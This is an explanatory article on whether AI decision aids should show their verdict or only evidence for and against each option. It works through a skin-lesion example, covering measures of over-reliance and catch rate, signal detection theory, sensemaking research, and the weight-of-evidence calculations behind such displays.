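# Evidence or Recommendation: Does Withholding an AI System's Verdict Help People Catch Its Errors?

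## What a decision aid can show, and how reliance on it is measured

A decision aid is a computer system that helps a person make a decision but leaves the choice to them. Doctors, lenders and judges use such aids, and many of the newer ones run on AI. A model takes in a case, such as a photograph of a patient's skin, and computes the most likely answer, which is the system's verdict. A recommendation design shows the person this verdict, with or without an explanation. Other designs withhold it and show only evidence. Miller (2023) proposed the best known of these, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. In this design, the person picks a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it.

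The dispute over these designs is mostly about what people do when the AI system is wrong. Someone who sees a wrong verdict may accept it. If they see only the evidence, they have to reach their own answer. They might notice the mistake as they do, but they might also lose the benefit of the system's correct verdicts.

### One lesion on four screens

Miller's example is the diagnosis of a skin lesion, with seven possible answers that include melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and several harmless conditions. The lesion is on the patient's back, and its position, colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding are evidence for basal cell carcinoma, a common cancer that rarely spreads. An asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour are evidence against it. Suppose the lesion is really a melanoma, which is far more dangerous, but the system's verdict is basal cell carcinoma.

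The doctor has a chance of catching this because the asymmetry is visible in the photograph. Asymmetry is the A in the ABCD signs of melanoma. *SketchXplain* (2026), a project that explains image classifiers with sketches, describes these signs as uneven halves, ragged edges, several shades of colour and a diameter above 6 millimetres. Whether the doctor looks for asymmetry may depend on what the screen shows.

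The simplest decision aid shows a doctor only its verdict, such as "basal cell carcinoma." Miller points out that a person can then judge the verdict only by their own expertise and general facts such as the system's accuracy. The accuracy figure is the same for everyone, so it cannot help the doctor tell whether the verdict is right for a particular patient.

If the aid adds an explanation, the doctor also reads the reasons for the verdict, which here are the position, colour, scarring and bleeding. A common format, the contrastive explanation, gives reasons for the verdict and reasons against the alternatives. Miller calls this persuasive because it offers nothing in favour of melanoma and may leave out the asymmetry. Some explanations are less one-sided. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a house-price experiment with members of the public in which the people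 who saw a verdict also saw which features of the house counted against it.

An evidence-only display removes the verdict. The doctor might see all the diagnoses with the findings sorted under each. A skin-cancer prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) lists the evidence for and against each hypothesis it suggests, shows where a finding came from with a heatmap over the image, and lets the doctor delete a finding or move it to the other side. Le and colleagues tested a display that shows much less, using house prices. People saw the evidence behind the hidden verdict, but not which answer that evidence was about. With a display like this, our doctor would see that bleeding counts for a diagnosis and asymmetry counts against it, but would have to guess which diagnosis.

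The last screen shows evidence on request. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working tool of this kind, EvaSKan. The user uploads a magnified image of the lesion, selects one of seven diagnoses and clicks a button. The tool then marks features in the image, scores how much each counts for or against the selected diagnosis, and shows five training images with the same feature. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees the evidence for and against that diagnosis, but has to think of asking about melanoma to see the evidence for it. Miller's prototype reduces this problem by printing the likelier diagnoses in bold, three of the seven in his example, without ranking them.

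The same model, with the same mistake in it, runs behind all four screens.

### Errors in two directions

Psychologists describe two biases that can affect how people use a decision aid. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other information, including what one can see for oneself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing AI systems to stay alert to this bias. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learned first and to revise too little in light of later evidence. A verdict at the top of the screen can serve as an anchor, and so can a doctor's own first hunch.

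Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. It leads people to reject output from a machine that they would have accepted from a human, sometimes because they have seen the machine make mistakes. For example, a doctor who remembers a system's error from last month may dismiss its verdict when it correctly identifies a melanoma.

A study of decision aids therefore has to count two kinds of failure. Over-reliance means ending with the system's answer when that answer is wrong, and under-reliance means ending with a different answer when the system's answer is right. Each is a fraction of its own set of cases:

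$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the system is wrong and the person gives its answer}}{\text{all cases where the system is wrong}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the system is right and the person gives another answer}}{\text{all cases where the system is right}}$$

Reporting only over-reliance or only under-reliance is close to useless, because a doctor who ignores the system completely may have very low over-reliance, and one who accepts everything has no under-reliance. Reporting overall accuracy does not solve this problem either. In an invented example, two groups of doctors each judge the same 100 lesions as melanoma or not melanoma, with a system that is right on 80 of them.

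| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| System right (80 cases), doctors agree | 76 | 64 |
| System right (80 cases), doctors disagree | 4 | 16 |
| System wrong (20 cases), doctors agree | 16 | 4 |
| System wrong (20 cases), doctors disagree | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |

Both groups get 80 lesions right. Group A accepts four-fifths of the system's mistakes, while Group B catches four-fifths of them but also rejects 16 correct verdicts. A hospital that wants a human check on its software would much prefer Group B, but could not tell the groups apart by accuracy alone.

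Published studies do not always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured whether people's reliance was appropriate. Even among these, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Other studies combine the two into a single score, which can rise even when people correct wrong advice no more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

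### When rejecting a wrong answer is not enough

When there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects a wrong verdict must choose the right one, but with seven, the doctor can reject it and still be wrong. Suppose a patient has melanoma and the system's verdict is basal cell carcinoma. The doctor might reject that verdict, diagnose a benign keratosis instead and send the patient home. The doctor has not over-relied on the system, but rejecting its verdict has not helped the patient, whose melanoma is still undiagnosed.

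The catch rate is the share of the system's errors on which the person's final answer is right. Suppose the system is wrong on 20 lesions, and the doctor accepts its answer on 8, picks a different wrong diagnosis on 5 and finds the right one on 7. Over-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and the catch rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The two don't add up to 100% because on the other 5 lesions the doctor rejected the system's answer but still got the diagnosis wrong.

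In one of the central experiments on the subject, Le and colleagues' written definition of over-reliance is giving the same answer as the model when the model is wrong. Their printed formula instead counts every case where the model and the person are both wrong, whether or not their answers match. The two can differ because participants chose between a low, a medium and a high price. For the 20 lesions above, the written definition gives 40% and the formula gives 65%. Subtracting the published percentages from 100 gives the catch rate if they follow the formula, but only an upper limit on the catch rate if they follow the written definition. Under-reliance doesn't have this ambiguity, because when the model is right, any different answer is wrong.

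### Whose answer was it?

Suppose the doctor had already decided on basal cell carcinoma before seeing the same verdict on the screen. The definition above counts this as over-reliance, even though the verdict may not have changed the doctor's decision. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to measuring reliance by agreement, which cannot distinguish people who rely on the system from people whose own judgment happens to match it.

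A stricter definition comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own answer})$$

Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the system's. They compare the person's level of reliance with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, and they speak of over-reliance only when the person's level is higher. A doctor might be right 60% of the time alone, work with a system that is right 90% of the time, and have no way of telling which of its verdicts are wrong. The doctor's best policy is then to accept every verdict.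 Over-reliance would be 100% by the usual measure, the share of wrong verdicts accepted, but zero by Guo and colleagues' definition. Telling this doctor to be more sceptical would make the results worse, because the problem is an inability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

To use the stricter definition, researchers need to know the person's own answer, so they usually ask for it before the system's advice appears. By Raees and Papangelis's count, 20 of their 22 experiments did this. But asking first is also a well-known intervention against over-reliance. It is a form of cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they see the verdict. The measurement therefore changes the behaviour it is supposed to record, and a recommendation design tested this way is not quite the one a busy clinic would install.

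### Reliance on a verdict nobody saw

Evidence-only displays make reliance even harder to measure, because a person cannot accept or reject a verdict that the screen never shows. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that argues for each of two options and recommends neither, and ask how to measure reliance on it.

When a display gives no verdict, researchers can compare the person's answer with the verdict the system would have given. Le and colleagues did this, and they acknowledge that they were measuring agreement for the two displays without a verdict. They still label their results over-reliance and under-reliance for all three displays, so readers could easily assume the numbers mean the same thing for each.

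People can agree with a system's verdict without being influenced by it. A person who guesses at random among three price ranges will match a hidden wrong verdict a third of the time. Real agreement may well be higher, because a house or a lesion that misleads the model would often mislead a person too. A control group that works without any system shows how much agreement with the hidden verdict to expect from coincidence and shared difficulty. Le and colleagues had no such group.

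Conversely, users may be able to work out a verdict that the system withholds. In Le and colleagues' system, if all the answers are equally likely at the outset, the model's verdict is the answer with the largest total evidence. Anyone who can see the evidence for every option can find the verdict by adding up the bars, and may then rely on the system as heavily as someone who is shown the verdict.

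The catch rate avoids most of these problems. To compute it, a researcher needs to know which cases the system got wrong, the person's final answers and the correct answers, all of which are available whether or not the screen showed a verdict. The catch rate does not show why the person got the answer right, but it measures the same thing under every design.

### Confidence, sensitivity and threshold

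So far every answer has counted as simply right or wrong. The Brier score also takes in how sure the person was. It is the squared error of a stated probability, averaged over cases:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i - A_i)^2$$

Here $C_i$ is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the person gives to their answer in case $i$, and $A_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A doctor who is 90% sure of melanoma scores 0.01 if it is melanoma and 0.81 if it is not. At 60% sure, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. Two doctors who are each right on eight lesions out of ten can score differently. One who is 90% sure every time averages 0.17, while one who is 90% sure when right but only 60% sure when wrong averages 0.08. The score does not distinguish a confident false alarm from a confident miss.

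Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, deals with direction by splitting performance into two quantities. Imagine that each output of the system strikes the doctor as more or less convincing. Right outputs are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for the standard case; at zero the doctor cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. The evidence threshold, $c$, is how convincing an output must be before the doctor accepts it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compute the two as

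$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the hit rate (here, the share of right outputs the doctor accepts), $F$ is the false alarm rate (the share of wrong outputs the doctor accepts) and $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A doctor who accepts 84% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of about −0.5. Another who accepts 50% and 16% also has a sensitivity of about 1, with a threshold of about +0.5. They are equally good at telling the outputs apart, and the second demands more before saying yes.

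With two options, the false alarm rate is over-reliance and the hit rate is one minus under-reliance. For the two invented groups, the formulas give Group A a sensitivity of 0.80 and a threshold of −1.24, and Group B a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of 0. Group B's sensitivity is about twice as high, and Group A reaches 80% accuracy mainly by accepting nearly everything from a system that is usually right.

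An interface could change sensitivity or the threshold. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, and its preconditions include accessible, relevant cues and an overseer able to notice them. A screen that points out a lesion's asymmetry might raise sensitivity, while one that prints a verdict in large type might only lower the threshold.

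Studies differ in what they treat as the signal. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat an error in the system's output as the signal, so a person with a low threshold reports more errors and accepts less of the output. Benk and Miller take the signal from the task itself, in which participants judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. In the clinic, the equivalent signal would be melanoma, and a lower threshold would mean more needless biopsies and fewer missed cancers, whatever the system's verdict. Taking the signal from the task makes designs easier to compare, because researchers can compute both quantities for people who saw a verdict, people who saw only evidence and people who had no system.

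## The case for evidence without a verdict

Miller introduces his proposal with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have both shown excellent judgement on hard decisions. Bluster always gives you an opinion on what to do, confident or not, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. If you suggest something else, Prudence does the same for that, and always leaves the decision to you.

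Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, and three picked Bluster. This is weak evidence about what people want from a real tool. He also reports an earlier experiment in which participants least liked the interfaces that were best at stopping them from accepting wrong answers, probably because those interfaces made them think harder.

He thinks most decision aids are Blusters, and his case against them has two premises. The first is that a recommendation takes control away from the person, because the system picks which answer to discuss. A doctor who suspects melanoma can reject a verdict of basal cell carcinoma, but the system then has little else to offer. The second is that recommendations don't fit the way people make decisions. This premise depends on a theory of how people decide.

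### How people get from a surprise to a diagnosis

The theory starts with abductive reasoning, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described as forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how likely they are. Miller divides it into five steps. A doctor notices something unexpected, such as a mole that has changed colour. They make some informed guesses about the cause. They look for findings that support or undermine each guess, and may think of new guesses as they go. They settle on the explanation that fits best, perhaps only for now. If a biopsy later contradicts it, they start again.

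A doctor who is given a verdict of "basal cell carcinoma" has to work out not only what is wrong with the patient, but also why the software produced that answer and whether its reasoning was sound. An ordinary explanation of the verdict helps only with understanding the software. Evaluative AI instead gives the doctor evidence about the diseases that might explain the lesion. This is a good argument for the design, although the doctor sometimes needs to understand the software's reasoning too. If a model has reacted to a pen mark beside the lesion, the doctor's best chance of catching the mistake may be to ask how the model got its answer.

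Miller builds his design on a more detailed account, the Data/Frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues. A frame is a story that explains what is going on, such as "this is a slow-growing cancer." *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The frame affects which facts a person notices, and those facts can change the frame. People may elaborate their frame, question it, defend it, compare it with others, look for a new one or replace it.

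On this account, experts use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options and then examine them one at a time. Miller therefore disagrees with researchers who want decision aids to suppress fast, intuitive thinking. He cites a gastroenterology study in which intuition produced better diagnoses than methodical hypothesis testing. In his design, the doctor starts with a hunch and uses the machine to help test it.

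The same theory explains how a hunch can go wrong. Sieck and colleagues describe people who explain away facts that don't fit their frame, or play down their importance. A doctor who is sure of basal cell carcinoma could see "asymmetric shape" listed as evidence against it and decide the photograph was taken at an odd angle.

### What the anaesthesiology residents did

Miller's main evidence that testing a hunch works is Rudolph's (2003) *Into the big muddy and out again*, which studied how anaesthesiology residents in a simulated emergency get stuck on a wrong diagnosis despite growing signs that it is wrong. According to Miller's summary, residents who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The residents who made the best decisions jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

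*Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) describes a simulation in which 39 residents each took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin. Her ventilation was failing because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. Several other diagnoses were plausible, but each conflicted with some of the evidence. Only 9 residents found the real cause.

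Rudolph sorted the residents into four groups. Two residents stalled, never settling on a diagnosis they could act on. The fixated residents repeated the same treatment and took its results as support for their first idea. Others, whom she called diagnostic vagabonds, came up with many diagnoses but barely tested any. The adaptive residents worked through the standard treatments and tests for one diagnosis and moved to another when those failed.

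Morrison and colleagues then built a mathematical model of these patterns. In the model, a doctor who finds the current diagnosis more plausible pays less attention to new evidence:

$$w = (1 - p)^k$$

Here $p$ is how plausible the doctor finds the current diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight they give to new evidence. The remaining $1 - w$ goes to the assumption that the diagnosis is right. The exponent $k$ sets how much the doctor's belief in the diagnosis reduces $w$. At a plausibility of 0.8, a doctor with $k = 1$ gives new evidence a weight of 0.20, and one with $k = 0.15$ gives it 0.79. In the simulations, the first doctor fixated on a wrong diagnosis. The second reached the correct diagnosis but dropped it before enough evidence had come in to confirm it. An intermediate value of $k$ produced the adaptive pattern.

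The researchers designed the model to reproduce these patterns, so its output is not independent evidence for them. But the model does show how some stubbornness could help. Morrison and colleagues warn that training doctors too well to avoid fixation could turn them into vagabonds. An evidence-only display might have a similar effect, since a doctor can click through seven diagnoses in a few seconds without properly testing any.

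Rudolph's study supports Miller's view that testing a hunch is valuable, but it provides much less evidence about where the hunch should come from. No resident had an AI system, so the study cannot show that a machine's suggestion is a worse starting point than the doctor's own. The adaptive residents also got new information by treating the patient and seeing what happened, while a decision aid usually reorganises information it already has. The residents had about 25 minutes to save a patient's life, whereas Miller intends his design for unhurried decisions.

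### Justifying an answer and testing it

To justify an answer, you look for reasons to believe it, but to test it, you look for evidence that it is wrong. Sieck and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar in which participants started with a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes, then ran simulated experiments that contradicted it. Participants who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the real mechanism, while those who tried to explain the contradictory results usually did.

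A contrastive explanation gives only reasons that favor the AI's verdict, though it can look like a test because it mentions the alternatives. To test a verdict of basal cell carcinoma against melanoma, a doctor would also need the reasons against carcinoma and the reasons for melanoma. The explanations leave these out however many alternatives the doctor asks about.

The explanation also leaves out most of the comparisons. Seven diagnoses make 21 pairs, and only 6 of those include the verdict. A doctor who rejects the verdict, basal cell carcinoma, still has six diagnoses left, which make 15 pairs, and the explanation covers none of them. That could keep the catch rate low even when doctors reject a wrong verdict. Miller wants the system to compare any options the person chooses, and to show the evidence for and against each one, however likely the system rates it.

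Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot a system's mistakes in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies would have been more accurate still by itself. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people took part in each condition of each task.

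Some participants saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Both kinds of explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. This tended to raise their accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so explanations made little difference overall. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with the verdict and confidence alone, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation of the verdict.

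Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and so may have learned to trust it less.

The experiment also tested explanations of the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure, which is a step towards what Miller later proposed. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. The experiment never gave people evidence while hiding the AI's verdict, so it supports Miller's complaint about explanations but doesn't show that his alternative works.

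### The prototype and four rivals

Miller's lesion prototype shows what he would build instead. It highlights three diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a rough patch of skin caused by sun damage. He suggests that such a system could highlight every option whose probability is close enough to the highest, without showing the probabilities. He admits that these three would be an unlikely shortlist in practice, because actinic keratosis looks quite different from the other two.

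A doctor who starts with the hypothesis of basal cell carcinoma will see asymmetry listed as evidence against it. This might make them think of melanoma, and selecting it would bring up the evidence for and against that diagnosis. They can also use information about the patient that the system lacks. Miller leaves the problem of how to compute the evidence to existing techniques.

The prototype is less neutral than Prudence because its shortlist reflects the system's judgement about which diagnoses deserve attention. If the model badly misreads a melanoma, the shortlist may leave out melanoma. The doctor can still select it from the full list, but its absence from the shortlist gives them a reason not to.

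Miller compares evaluative AI with four other kinds of decision support, using six criteria he adapts from research on decision making. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow how it works.

| Kind of support | Finds or narrows options | Identifies possible outcomes | Helps judge likelihood | Weighs effects on people | Compares trade-offs | Helps people understand the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
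| Recommendation alone | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Recommendation with explanation | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Recommendation from an interpretable model | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Cognitive forcing | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" mostly means that the system gives this help only for the answer it recommends. He objects to cognitive forcing for the same reason, comparing it to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion. None of the designs helps people work out how much an outcome would matter to those it affects.

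Miller based these ratings on his own analysis of the designs, not on an experiment. The criteria cover the kinds of help a person gets, but not whether the person reaches the right answer. Evaluative AI could therefore deserve every "yes" in the table and still have a lower catch rate than a plain recommendation.

### Where the proposal applies

Miller proposes evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, when they are accountable for the result and have time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better when people have little time, the stakes are low or an organisation makes decisions at scale. By these criteria, evaluative AI suits a dermatologist with one puzzling lesion, but probably not a clinic that screens hundreds of photographs a day, even though a missed melanoma is just as dangerous there.

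He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He replies that they have more reason to engage with evaluative AI because it gives them more control and follows a process they would use anyway. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about behaviour. His second concession is that much of his evidence that people ignore explanations comes from members of the public doing low-stakes tasks, and experts with more to lose may behave differently. If they do, they might also pay more attention to explanations.

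Miller also concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort. A recommendation saves work by narrowing what a person has to consider, while Prudence adds to it. He expects that participants in experiments will often choose less work and get worse results, and he thinks designers may have to accept the extra effort if they want better decisions.

### Does more control mean fewer missed errors?

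Miller's argument supports two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that people have more control when they choose which hypotheses to examine. This is close to true by definition, and someone who values a doctor's independence might want the design for that reason alone. The second is that people will make fewer mistakes, including when the system is wrong. His most direct argument for this is that people can't follow a recommendation they aren't given. But the doctor can still mistake the patient's melanoma for basal cell carcinoma, either independently or because the evidence on the screen leans that way.

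Control helps only if the doctor thinks of melanoma or notices it on the list, the evidence includes something that points to it, and the doctor takes that evidence seriously. In an invented example, suppose a doctor who would otherwise miss the melanoma examines that diagnosis in 70% of cases, the display shows a telling sign in 60% of those, and the doctor acts on the sign 80% of the time. The doctor would catch about 34% of these errors (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8). More control might make the doctor more willing to act on the evidence, but it can't add a sign that the display lacks. It might even lower the 70%, because a doctor who is free to choose can examine only the diagnosis they already favour.

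Thinking of the right hypothesis can be the hardest part. Sieck and colleagues gave people a real problem from Kosovo, where US forces had withdrawn the armoured escorts from a bus that took Serb students to college. Ridership fell from 60–80 a day to 10. Participants with field experience were three to four times as likely as the others to ask why the students had stopped riding, or whether someone else was making the decision. But only three people in the experiment suggested the right answer, that the students' mothers would not let them ride. A tool that waited for each person to name a hypothesis would have helped very few of them.

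A system can also help people catch errors by taking some control away from them. It could make a doctor read the evidence against their chosen diagnosis before they can submit it. Miller's own research agenda includes a tool that shows nothing until the person has answered, then interrupts if its answer conflicts strongly enough with theirs. This could help a doctor who has missed a melanoma that the system detected. But if the doctor is right and the system is wrong, the interruption pushes the doctor towards the system's mistake.

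More recent work still presents evidence but may leave less of the reasoning to the person. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose computational argumentation, which represents how claims support and attack one another, as a formal basis for this approach. They envisage several models deliberating about hypotheses and evidence. Such a system might find objections that no doctor would have thought to ask for, but the doctor would direct less of the inquiry.

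In Benk and Miller's online experiment with 290 people, participants performed equally well with and without the AI's recommendation, but those who saw recommendations required less evidence before making a judgement. This supports Miller's view that a recommendation affects the way people decide.

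## How a system produces evidence for and against each option

Miller leaves open how a system should compute its evidence. Le and colleagues computed it with the same method for house prices and skin lesions. The method gives each finding a weight of evidence, the amount by which that finding raises or lowers the log odds of a hypothesis.

### From Bayes' rule to a bar on the screen

Let $h$ be a diagnosis, such as melanoma, let $\bar{h}$ stand for every other possibility, and let $x$ be a finding, such as an irregular border. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the diagnosis once the doctor has seen the finding:

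$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(x)}$$

The same rule holds for $\bar{h}$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(x)$ and leaves the odds of the diagnosis, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and rearranging gives

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})} = \log\frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(\bar{h} \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar{h})}$$

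There are two ways to calculate a finding's weight. One compares how common the finding is with and without the disease, and the other subtracts the log odds before the finding from the log odds after it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fever that is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it. The fever doubles the odds of flu, so its weight is log 2, whether flu is rare or widespread.

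The idea owes most to the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Good credits Peirce, the philosopher of abductive reasoning, with coming close to the same definition in 1878. Good's 1985 survey, *Weight of Evidence*, derives the formula from three requirements. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability, and separate weights should add up. Only the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's two probabilities meets all three, apart from the choice of units. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten in the odds. A tenth of that, the deciban, is a factor of about 5/4, and Good thought it was about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive.

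Machine learning researchers took up the idea much later, to explain a model's output. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, describe a model that classified a breast tumour as malignant even though its radius and area counted slightly against this, because the concavity and compactness of the cells counted strongly for it. Le and colleagues run the same calculation for every possible answer, but withhold the verdict instead of explaining it.

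### A near tie

In an invented example, a lesion has an irregular border and bleeds. The doctor is considering three diagnoses that are equally likely at the outset, and the two findings are independent within each diagnosis. The weights use natural logarithms.

| | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an irregular border | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of bleeding | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
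| Weight of the irregular border | +1.16 | −0.51 | −1.01 |
| Weight of the bleeding | −0.56 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| Total | +0.60 | +0.88 | −2.40 |

Half of the lesions that are not melanoma are carcinomas and half are keratoses, so on average 25% have an irregular border. The first weight is therefore ln(0.8/0.25), or 1.16.

A recommendation design would show only "basal cell carcinoma," so the doctor would not learn that melanoma is almost as likely, at 44% against 50%. From a confidence figure of 50%, the doctor could tell that the system is unsure, but not which other diagnosis to worry about. The weights show that the border favours melanoma, the bleeding favours carcinoma, and neither fits a keratosis. The doctor then knows to look for something that separates the two cancers, or to take a biopsy. One of the houses in Le and colleagues' experiment had a similar near tie between a low and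 a medium price, and some participants noticed it.

The totals also reveal the hidden verdict, carcinoma. A designer could make the verdict harder to work out by showing less evidence. When there are many findings, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the largest weights, and they cite Good's rule of thumb of 2 as a cut-off. None of the six weights above reaches 2, so with that cut-off the doctor would see an empty screen. A display detailed enough to show how close two diagnoses are will usually also show which one is ahead.

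The example assumes that the three diagnoses start out equally likely. If carcinoma were four times as common as melanoma in this clinic, the same findings would make carcinoma 4.5 times as likely as melanoma, and the two would no longer be nearly tied. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore display the starting odds beside the weights, but seven of the ten machine learning practitioners who tried their tool struggled with that part.

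### Why the bars don't quite add up

The total for melanoma is 0.60, but the true change in its log odds is 0.47. Converting all three totals back into probabilities gives 48%, 55% and 4%, which add up to 107%.

The mistake is to treat bleeding and an irregular border as independent among lesions that are not melanoma. They are independent among carcinomas and among keratoses, but not in a mixture of the two. Six out of seven bleeding lesions in the mixture are carcinomas, which have irregular borders more often than keratoses do. So if a lesion bleeds and is not melanoma, the chance that its border is irregular is 29%, not 25%. The irregular border then counts for 1.03 instead of 1.16, and the total is 0.47.

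A designer can't fix this by assuming that the findings are independent in the mixture too. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* examines what follows from making both assumptions, a question that arose from early rule-based systems. If there are more than two possible answers, at most one piece of evidence can then change the probability of any given answer. *Independence assumptions and Bayesian updating* (1985) discusses the original theorem, which claimed that no evidence could change any answer's probability. Critics showed that this claim was too strong.

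The error is usually small, but it can change which diagnosis ranks first. Suppose two other findings have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.40 in melanoma, 0.90 and 0.17 in carcinoma, and 0.05 and 0.90 in keratosis. Melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, at 45% against 43% for carcinoma. But the totals are −0.46 for melanoma and +0.05 for carcinoma, so a system that picks the largest total, as Le and colleagues propose for equal starting odds, wrongly picks carcinoma.

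A weight that compares one option with all the others also depends on the mix of alternatives. In the table, bleeding counts against melanoma because half of the alternatives are carcinomas, which often bleed. If keratoses outnumbered carcinomas by nine to one, only 15% of the other lesions would bleed, and bleeding would count in favour of melanoma, with a weight of +0.29, so the bar for the same lesion would point the other way. This affects real tools because developers often balance their training data across diagnoses. Le and colleagues trained their skin tool on 1,000 images of each of seven diagnoses, although some are far rarer than others.

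Comparing two diagnoses directly avoids both problems. *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*, a section of E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, points out that the simple addition of evidence does not generalise beyond two hypotheses. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) likewise treats weights mainly as a tool for comparing pairs of hypotheses. Between melanoma and carcinoma, the border contributes ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, in favour of melanoma, and the bleeding contributes 1.10 in favour of carcinoma. The difference of 0.12 is exact, but it is only about half a deciban, at or below the limit of what Good thought people could perceive.

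The drawback is the number of pairs to compare. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues reduce it by comparing groups, for example viral with bacterial diseases and then flu with the other viral ones. For our lesion, a system could first compare the two cancers as a group with keratosis, which gives a weight of 2.14 in favour of cancer, and then compare the cancers with each other. The doctor would learn that this is very probably cancer and that the findings barely show which kind. But at every step, their procedure keeps the group that contains the model's verdict, so anyone who follows it to the end learns the verdict. An evaluative version would have to let the doctor choose the groups.

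Pairs don't help with findings that overlap. Suppose the system also lists a "jagged outline," which is another name for the irregular border. Adding its weight takes melanoma from 0.60 to 1.77 and carcinoma from 0.88 to 0.36. Melanoma is now ahead, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. The house-price model has this weakness because it treats the features of a house as independent within each price range, even though older houses may well be less likely to have central air conditioning.

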